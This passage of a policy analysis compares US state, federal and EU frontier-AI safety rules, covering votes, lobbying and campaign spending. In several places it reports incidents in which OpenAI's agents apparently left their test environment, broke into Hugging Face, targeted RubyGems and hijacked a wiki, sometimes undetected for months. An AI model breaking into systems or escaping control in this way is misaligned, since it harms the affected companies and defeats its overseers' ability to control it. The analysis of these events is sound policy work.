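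A state could argue from the word "new" that the clause stops only later duties, not those already in SB 53. On that reading, the bill would block Senator Gounardes's proposed verification rules in New York but leave the enacted laws in force. However, the clause also forbids states to "enforce" such obligations, and the summary shows that the sponsors meant to reach the existing statutes. A court would probably have to settle the question.

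The federal duties would be stronger than the state duties in several ways.

| Subject | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Content of frameworks | The developer decides, within ten required topics | Federal regulations set minimum requirements |
| Compliance audit | Illinois only, from 2028 | Every large frontier developer, each year |
| Judgement on whether safeguards are adequate | None by an outside body | Licensed verifiers assess the very largest developers |
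| Theft of model weights or loss of control | Reportable only if someone dies or is injured | Reportable without injury |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | None | Commerce Secretary may suspend development, release or internal use |
| Maximum penalty for most violations | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation per day |

The federal bill's definition of an incident would close the gap that the Hugging Face intrusion exposed, because the escape of OpenAI's agents would probably count as "loss of control".

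The bill also changes which companies face the heavier duties. It would define a large frontier developer as one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. This would cover a heavily funded start-up with revenue below the states' $500 million threshold, but not a laboratory with huge investments and almost no sales. Officials could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending by regulation but could not lower them, so if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

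Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in development spending over three years would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough, a check that critics said SB 53 lacked. It would have 72 hours to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it saw to the Commerce Secretary, and it could lose its licence for approving inadequate safeguards.

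The bill's standard is less reassuring, because it calls safeguards acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to bring $10 billion in benefits but has a 0.5% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $5 billion, so the model would pass if officials only compared the two sums. Most people would not accept those odds. The Commerce Department could write stricter rules for assessments, but the bill's definition would give companies a strong argument against them.

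Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that this leaves the decision to release a dangerous model with the company. That is only partly fair, because the emergency powers would let the government step in. Before completing a full finding, the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order could follow for 90 days, renewable on new findings. Anyone who broke an order could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison. These powers come closer to a ban on unreasonably risky releases than anything in state law. But they depend on an official's willingness to act, and they apply only once a catastrophic risk is "present or impending".

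The group's objection about timing is harder to answer. State powers would end as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and arrange their first audits. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, California might be unable to enforce its framework rules that year, and developers would not have to publish a federal framework until 2028. The market for licensed verifiers would take longer to develop. A simple amendment could keep state duties in force until the federal ones begin, so its absence is a weakness in the bill.

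State attorneys general could receive the reports and sue over violations, but under the verification rules the US attorney general could take over. A federal case would suspend a state's case about the same violations. This arrangement works well if the federal government wants to enforce the law. If it doesn't, states could still act on their own, unless federal lawyers put the states' cases on hold by filing a weak one.

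Some state powers would probably survive preemption. The sponsors' summary omits the whistleblower protections in the June draft, but the preemption clause does not cover such protections, so California and Illinois could continue to protect employees. Bonta's suit against OpenAI could probably continue too, since it rests on generally applicable laws.

The FRONTIER Act would thus take over the states' work and extend it, but remove the states' freedom to go further. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Obernolte, who had opposed licences for frontier models in 2024, now proposed letting the government halt a model's development. But the bill was still in committee in September, and it will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Sponsors give up much less for a bill that never reaches a vote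 than a government does for a law, so the bill is modest evidence of commitment.

### The Senate talks and the November proposals

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating a different bargain with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar in September. Their draft would override state AI laws but require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a release it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

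These closely resemble the duty of care and the release ban in SB 1047. Cruz's involvement is striking because he was now discussing rules stricter than the states' own. A year earlier, he had led the Senate campaign for the moratorium, which would have stopped states from regulating AI without offering federal safety rules in return.

The senators had published no text by mid-September, and Reuters based its report on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The negotiators still disagreed about how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to test their models with government experts. If the final text had a vague duty of care and a blocking power that officials could rarely use, it could erase the state reporting rules without replacing them. The breadth of the override also matters, because the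 Reuters report refers to state AI laws in general, whereas the FRONTIER Act is limited to catastrophic risk.

In November Trahan proposed federal rules that would leave stronger state laws in place. So did Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, in a separate proposal. The federal minimum wage works this way, setting a national rate that states can exceed. A federal minimum for frontier AI would extend basic duties to the whole country while Illinois kept its audit requirement and New York its 72-hour deadline.

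Companies would lose the single national standard that is the usual argument for preemption. In a statement published by Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised its uniform standards as an alternative to a patchwork of state rules. But the three state laws are so similar that the current patchwork is a small burden. Uniformity would matter more if states began to set different safety standards, but preemption would then also remove the most protection.

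Trahan's November position differs markedly from the permanent bar she sponsored in July. Americans for Responsible Innovation had run advertisements in her home state against a ban on state AI laws, and this kind of pressure may have contributed.

| Proposal | Effect on the state frontier duties | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Erase them | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
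| Block in the defence bill, 2025 | Erase them | Republicans dropped it |
| Executive order, December 2025 | No direct effect, but a threat of lawsuits and lost funding | In force, apparently with no suit against a frontier law |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Adopt most of them nationally and bar state versions for three years | Sponsors replaced it with the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Adopt and strengthen most of them, and bar state versions permanently | Not enacted |
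| Senate draft, September 2026 | Replace them with a duty of care and a power to block releases | Not enacted |
| Proposals by Trahan and by Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, November 2026 | Keep the stronger ones | Not enacted |

In 2025, opponents of the state laws asked states to stop regulating and offered nothing in return. By the summer of 2026, even the legislators who wrote preemption bills accepted that the largest developers should have legal duties to manage catastrophic risk. CSIS had suggested that the state laws could serve as a blueprint for a federal law that would override them, and the Obernolte–Trahan bills largely fit that description. The states deserve some credit for this change, because politicians who want to preempt an existing law have to say what will replace it. Mythos and the summer's hacks also changed the politics, so the state laws don't fully explain the new federal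 bills.

### Federal action without a new law

The Trump administration meanwhile began to control some releases itself. The June 2026 executive order described a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, much older powers over what American companies may send abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice, even though the June order disclaims any licence requirement.

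No state frontier law would have let a governor do what the Commerce Department did in June. The administration takes at least the national security dangers of frontier models seriously. But developers have no published standard to meet, and The Information reported in November that officials were refusing to release information about the review framework. A later administration could drop the practice without asking Congress. The FRONTIER Act would limit this discretion by making its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also let a developer sue if officials tried another way.

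Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Under deadlines announced on 3 December, the companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The auditor deadline falls a year before Illinois's audit duty begins.

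The accord's commitments are voluntary, like the Seoul commitments of 2024. A company that misses the deadline would embarrass itself and perhaps anger the president, but it would break no law. The accord is still notable because the same administration had set up a task force to attack state AI laws nine months earlier. It suggests that federal attention to frontier risk returned in 2026, though in a form that a change of mood could end quickly.

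### The European Union's delays

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, signed an open letter asking the Commission to delay parts of the AI Act for two years. The delay would have covered the rules for general-purpose models, due that August, and the rules for high-risk systems, due in August 2026. High-risk systems are AI products used in sensitive areas, such as sorting job applicants or assessing loans. The Commission refused, published the Code of Practice a week later and let the rules for general-purpose models take effect on time.

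The European Commission's resistance to delaying the high-risk rules lasted only a few months. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws, and EU lawmakers adopted the AI part in 2026. High-risk systems in areas such as employment and credit now have until December 2027 to comply, and AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices has until August 2028.

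The duties for models with systemic risk stayed on schedule, and the Commission's enforcement powers over them began on 2 August 2026 as planned. The original Act already set the later deadline of August 2027 for older models.

The different treatment probably has practical causes. European standards bodies had fallen behind in writing the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow when preparing high-risk systems, and several member states had been slow to name the national authorities that would supervise companies. Neither problem affected the most capable models as much, because developers could use the Code and the Commission was the only supervisor. The model duties had also applied for more than three months when the Commission proposed the Omnibus, so a delay would have meant suspending rules that companies were already following.

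The two sets of rules also have different opponents. The high-risk rules affect many European manufacturers, banks and employers, who could complain to their own governments about the cost. The systemic-risk rules apply to only a handful of developers, most of them American. European politicians could keep those rules without burdening many local companies, but they risked a dispute with the Trump administration, which had been pressing the EU to relax its digital regulation.

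The survival of the systemic-risk duties is therefore moderate evidence of commitment. The EU kept them when a broad delay was available and popular with industry, and Mistral did not get the pause it had asked for. But the Commission had a good technical excuse to delay the high-risk rules and no comparable excuse to delay the systemic-risk duties, so the decision doesn't show that it would have kept those duties however strong the pressure. A harder test would come if a large European developer or the US government demanded relief during an enforcement case.

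## Who supports the rules and what produced them

The state laws passed by wide margins with votes from both parties. But a few advocacy groups promoted the bills, and voters rank AI low among their concerns, so the votes may not show the broad support Leicht thought AI safety lacked in 2025. The laws' origins matter too, because a government that acts only after a frightening incident may lose interest if nothing similar happens for a while.

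### The votes

LegiScan's *CA SB53* and PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* record the votes on California's bill. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* gives the New York Senate's vote on Governor Hochul's changes.

| Date | Bill and chamber | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | SB 53, California Senate, early version | 37 | 0 |
| September 2025 | SB 53, California Assembly, final version | 59 | 7 |
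| September 2025 | SB 53, California Senate, final version | 29 | 8 |
| January 2026 | RAISE Act amendments, New York Senate | 58 | 1 |
| May 2026 | SB 315, Illinois Senate | 52 | 5 |
| May 2026 | SB 315, Illinois House | 110 | 0 |

SB 53 evidently lost some support, though not much, when it gained transparency duties. In May 2025, when the bill covered only whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, no senator voted against it and only three of the 40 did not vote. Eight senators opposed the final version, so at least five of them had supported the early one.

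New York's 58 to 1 Senate vote is harder to interpret. It was on amendments that removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the fines, so a senator could have supported them either to save the law or because they weakened it. The Senate had approved the original bill seven months earlier, on 12 June 2025, after the Assembly did, according to *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul’s signature* (2025).

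Illinois came closest to unanimity, with five opponents, all Republican senators (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). But OpenAI and Anthropic supported that bill, so voting for it carried little political risk. A large majority is also weak evidence of how strict a bill is, since the much tougher SB 1047 had won one too.

### What voters want

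In a March 2026 NBC News poll, 57% of voters thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). This figure is about AI as a whole, so it includes people who worry about their jobs or their children as well as those who fear a catastrophe. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 70% endorsed the extinction statement, but that was a different question, so the two figures can't show a trend.

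Newer evidence supports Leicht's objection about priorities. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, surveyed more than 6,000 people on 39 issues. AI had gained more in importance than any other issue but still ranked 29th. Rogelberg published these results in June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so AI may rank higher now.

In May 2026, California also opened an online consultation on AI to all its residents, and it published the results in October. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), participants most wanted to hold AI companies accountable for the harm they cause, to protect people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and to set rules on where and how people may use AI. Participants chose to take part, so they may not be typical Californians. Their priorities are closer to consumer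 and environmental protection than to catastrophic risk, and SB 53 only partly meets their demand for accountability because it gives victims of an AI accident no right to compensation.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026. Leading the Future, a political spending group that wants lighter regulation, spent $8 million against him. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Groups that favour safety rules, including the Anthropic-backed Public First Action, spent $19 million supporting Bores. In June he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote.

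Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so voters did not reject it by choosing him, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) points out. He was also the favourite and had help from a $10 million contribution by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin worked on California's law, so he has a reason to read the result that way. Adam Kovacevich, whose trade group, Chamber of Progress, opposed the RAISE Act, has the opposite interest, but he also doubts that the money achieved much. He told Rogelberg he was not convinced that AI was a top priority for voters.

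Two of the leading candidates in the Manhattan Democratic primary saw no danger in supporting the law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, took a greater political risk. His transparency bill had failed after the White House opposed it, but he kept criticising the AI industry's political spending and won his race for the state Senate the same week. One local victory is weak evidence, but it suggests that a Republican can defy President Trump on this subject and still win an election.

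By late June, AI-related groups had spent more than $50 million on the 2026 elections, with nearly $28 million coming from the pro-safety side and $22 million from its opponents. In February, Anthropic had announced that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, saying that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) describes the three linked groups through which Public First Action works, one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both. Federal election law does not require Public First Action to name its donors, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money came from people with no stake in an AI company. The campaign spending is better evidence of a dispute within the AI industry than of a popular movement.

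### The people who promoted the bills

California's official bill analyses list an outside organisation that proposes a bill as its source. For SB 53, a floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025) lists Economic Security California Action, which campaigns mainly on incomes and corporate power. Encode, founded by young activists, also worked on the bill. Both groups had co-sponsored SB 1047 in 2024 with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, where Calvin then worked.

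Moses cites an estimate that only about 15 people work full time on AI safety in California's legislature. He could find two organisations in the field, Encode and the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, not counting groups that focus on child safety or merely endorse bills. In Illinois, Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI helped shape SB 315.

These numbers fit the argument about elite origin, but they don't prove that support is narrow. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the opposition to SB 53 came from the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups, which opposed the bill unless its author amended it. That was not a mass movement either. The small number of advocates matters more after a law passes, when someone has to read the new frameworks, comment on draft regulations and notice when an amendment narrows a definition.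 Fifteen people can do only a limited amount of this work.

### Why companies support some of the laws

Cost seems to explain much of the companies' position. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against SB 1047, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*. OpenAI also opposed SB 53 and subpoenaed Calvin for all his documents about the bill. It asked Governor Newsom to treat its signing of the EU's Code of Practice as compliance with California's requirements. In 2026 it supported the Illinois bill. By then it already had to meet California's rules, so a third law with almost the same text added little work apart from the audit.

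OpenAI also stood to gain from the states' shared wording. Dougherty reports that lawmakers estimate California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market, with about 20% of the population. If the same wording covers enough of the market, other states have less reason to write a stricter law.

The annual audit is the main problem for this explanation, because it lets outsiders read confidential records. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill anyway. They may have thought the audit worthwhile, or they may have preferred to accept a check on whether they keep their promises before a legislature proposed checking the promises themselves, which Wisor wants next.

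Anthropic's support is the hardest to explain by the rules' low cost alone. It tentatively supported SB 1047 after amendments, when the bill still had its release ban, and has since paid millions to oppose a federal freeze on state laws. A company that only wanted cheap rules could have stayed quiet. But Anthropic markets itself as the careful developer, and rules that make competitors copy its practices could help its business. Its spending shows that it wants the laws to survive, but not how much of that is conviction.

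The laws do not rest on an industry consensus. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped finance a group that attacked the RAISE Act's sponsor, while OpenAI endorsed a close copy of the act in Illinois. Companies have mostly backed requirements that let them decide whether to release a model. Their response to a law that let a state make that decision would be much better evidence of what they are willing to accept.

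### How the European rules began

The events of 2023 shaped the EU's rules for models less than they shaped the state laws. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT was released, and the proposal classified AI systems by use. It would have set strict rules for software that screened job applicants, but it had no separate category for general-purpose models.

Governments noticed the gap in 2022. That May, France, which then chaired the meetings of member states, proposed covering general-purpose AI. In December, the member states agreed on a common position that covered it and left the Commission to work out later how the requirements for high-risk systems would apply. ChatGPT had been available for less than a week, so the position could not have been a response to it or to the pause letter of March 2023.

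The events of 2023 changed the content of these rules. That year, the Parliament voted for duties on foundation models, and negotiators created the category of models with systemic risk. The list of specific dangers came later, with the Code of Practice.

Europe would probably have regulated general-purpose models without the surge of concern in 2023, but it would have been less likely to single out the most capable ones and require their developers to look for catastrophic dangers. ChatGPT's public success also gave legislators a reason to act, and its influence can't be separated from that of the scientists' warnings because both reached Brussels in the same months.

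### How the state rules began

The state laws grew directly out of events in 2023. That September, Senator Wiener published an outline of a frontier safety bill, and a month later Biden's order supplied the compute threshold. Wiener introduced SB 1047 the following February. One of its co-sponsors was the political arm of the organisation behind the one-sentence statement on extinction.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) starts its account of SB 53 with that failed bill, and the California Report links the two. A California Legislature analysis describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". The committee's July 2025 amendments took more from the report, including capability thresholds. They also limited the heavier duties to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue, which had risen to $500 million by the time the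 bill passed.

New York and Illinois then borrowed California's text, and even the Illinois audit has a precedent in SB 1047.

This is strong evidence that the surge of 2023 supplied the ideas and some of the people. The veto is equally strong evidence that it had not persuaded Newsom to accept their main proposals. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California had urged him to reject SB 1047, complaining that it focused on "extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks". One of them, Scott Peters, became a sponsor two years later of the FRONTIER Act, which would let the federal government halt the development of a dangerous model. His sponsorship suggests something changed between 2024 and 2026, though the bill would also override state rules like those he had opposed.

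### The order of events

The timeline sets the laws and later proposals beside the incidents and advances in capability that might have caused them.

| Date | Laws and proposals | AI incidents and advances |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | Commission proposes the AI Act; member states add general-purpose AI | ChatGPT released, November 2022 |
| 2023 | EU negotiators agree duties for models with systemic risk | GPT-4 released, March |
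| 2024 | AI Act enters into force; Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | |
| July–December 2025 | EU Code of Practice; SB 53 and the RAISE Act signed | |
| March 2026 | New York amends the RAISE Act | |
| April 2026 | | Anthropic announces Mythos |
| May 2026 | Illinois legislature passes SB 315; New York senator proposes outside verification (Assembly version in July) | OpenAI's agents target RubyGems, but the public does not know |
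| June 2026 | Draft of the Great American AI Act; executive order on voluntary review of new models | |
| 6 July 2026 | Illinois governor signs SB 315 | |
| 11–21 July 2026 | | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face; OpenAI admits it on 21 July |
| Late July 2026 | FRONTIER Act; federal "kill switch" bill | |
| August 2026 | Commission begins to enforce the rules for models | |
| Early and mid-September 2026 | California enacts SB 813 and AB 1405; Senate talks on federal rules | OpenAI's hijacking of a wiki and the RubyGems activity become public |
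| 18–29 September 2026 | Newsom's order; Hochul raises a kill switch; White House accord | |
| November 2026 | California's recommendations; two proposals for federal minimum rules | |

Legislators in the EU, California and New York acted on forecasts of a danger they had not yet seen, so the weaknesses of their laws are a fair measure of how much they were willing to do about it.

Illinois passed its bill after Mythos but before the Hugging Face attack. At the signing, the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said the harms were not theoretical. He cited a mass shooting that he called AI-inspired and an AI-assisted attack on a water utility, and he alluded to Mythos. These events may have helped the audit requirement pass, but they can't explain the rest of the bill, which Illinois took from two older laws.

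A proposal can also come after an incident without being a response to it. Spangler reports that on 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced a bill to make developers keep the ability to shut down their systems. OpenAI had admitted its role in the attack two days earlier. Legislators seldom write a bill in two days, so they probably did most of the work before the admission. Newsom signed California's SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026, but both bills dated from 2025.

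### California since September 2026

In California, SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme of accredited auditors, called independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. If someone later sues a developer over harm from its AI, a court can treat an SB 813 assessment as relevant but not conclusive, which gives companies a modest reason to volunteer. The two laws prepare a supply of auditors for mandatory audits, which California has not imposed.

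Newsom's order of 18 September was the first step towards such a duty. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) told the Government Operations Agency to publish the criteria for verification organisations by May 2027. It also asked for advice on mandatory verification, embedded auditors and kill switches, and raised the idea of widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover the kind of loss of control that companies had recently reported.

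The order's preamble is unusually clear about what prompted it. It cites AI agents that had bypassed security measures and hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months, and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products. Politicians do not always give their real reasons, but Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, independently describes the order as a response to alarm over these incidents.

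The agency delivered its recommendations in November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists four outside experts who advised it: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and regulation at Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; and Rob Reich of Stanford, a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. Most of the proposals from the agency and these experts have a counterpart in SB 1047.

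| Recommendation, November 2026 | Closest provision of SB 1047, 2024 |
|---|---|
| The state sets baseline standards for all AI companies | Duty of reasonable care, for the most powerful models only |
| Independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment | Annual independent audit |
| Wider incident reporting | Reports of autonomous behaviour that raises the risk of critical harm |
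| State power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency | Developers must be able to shut their models down |
| State power to cap recursive self-improvement | None |

Recursive self-improvement means that an AI model designs its own successor without human input. A cap on it would go beyond anything in the four laws and beyond the questions in Newsom's order.

The first recommendation would address the complaint that California sets no standard a model has to meet. It would also apply to far more companies than SB 53 does, because it covers all AI developers. That could turn start-ups, which SB 53 mostly spared, into opponents.

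None of this is binding yet. Newsom presented the plan in Washington less than two months before the end of his term and urged Congress to adopt it or treat it as a minimum. He will not have to negotiate the bill, defend it against lobbyists or find the money for it. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

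A new California law would need broad support to take effect quickly. Most bills there take effect the January after they pass, so one passed in 2027 would normally start in 2028. An urgency clause would avoid the delay but needs two-thirds of each house, which is 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. SB 53 received 59 and 29. A bill with the same support could narrowly pass with an urgency clause, but one that included a shutdown power could do so only if it lost no more than five of those votes in the Assembly and two in the Senate. Moses expects some version of that power to pass, even though AI companies tend to oppose it.

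### New York since September 2026

Three days after Newsom's order, Hochul told a news conference that New York might look into safeguards such as a kill switch. Bores and Gounardes, whose bill she had cut back nine months earlier, stood beside her. She called President Trump's approach to AI an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions".

Her remark is weaker evidence than Newsom's order because she set no deadline and asked no agency for a plan. She had been more willing to act on data centres, about which residents have more immediate grievances, and in July imposed a year-long moratorium on building large ones. The New York bills that would restore independent verification and set minimum standards come from the legislature.

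### What the dates can separate

The best comparison is between the same politicians' positions before and after the summer of 2026. Wiener, Bores and Gounardes had proposed audits and release bans when the dangers were still mostly forecasts. Their commitment dates from the debates of 2023 and 2024, and the hacks did not change their position. Newsom and Hochul had heard the same warnings and rejected the strongest provisions, but both began to talk about shutdown powers within about two months of OpenAI's admission.

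New events therefore explain the governors' change of position much better than a commitment from 2023. Other causes may have contributed. Executives of several AI companies had called for slower development that month, which made it politically safer for a governor to demand stricter rules, and Newsom was close to leaving office. But it is hard to believe he would have revived the kill switch in September if OpenAI's agents had stayed in their test environment.

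The earlier work still affected what the governors could propose, because SB 1047 had already set out much of what they now wanted and its supporters were still in the legislature or in advocacy groups. Without that bill, Newsom would probably have needed longer to produce a plan, and the plan might have looked quite different.

This sequence only partly matches the plan in the California Report, which was for disclosure to give officials the evidence for stricter rules. Stricter proposals did follow within a year of the signing of SB 53, the state's disclosure law, but the evidence for them came mainly from Hugging Face, independent researchers and the developers' own announcements. The state held that SB 53 did not even require a report of the main incident.

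If California enacts a shutdown power in 2027, the law will be weaker evidence of lasting commitment than it would have been in 2024, because it will have followed the recent hacks. New York's verification bill is slightly stronger evidence. Gounardes introduced it in May, when Mythos was public but the attack on Hugging Face had not yet happened, so the attack cannot have prompted the proposal, though it could still lead his colleagues to vote for it.
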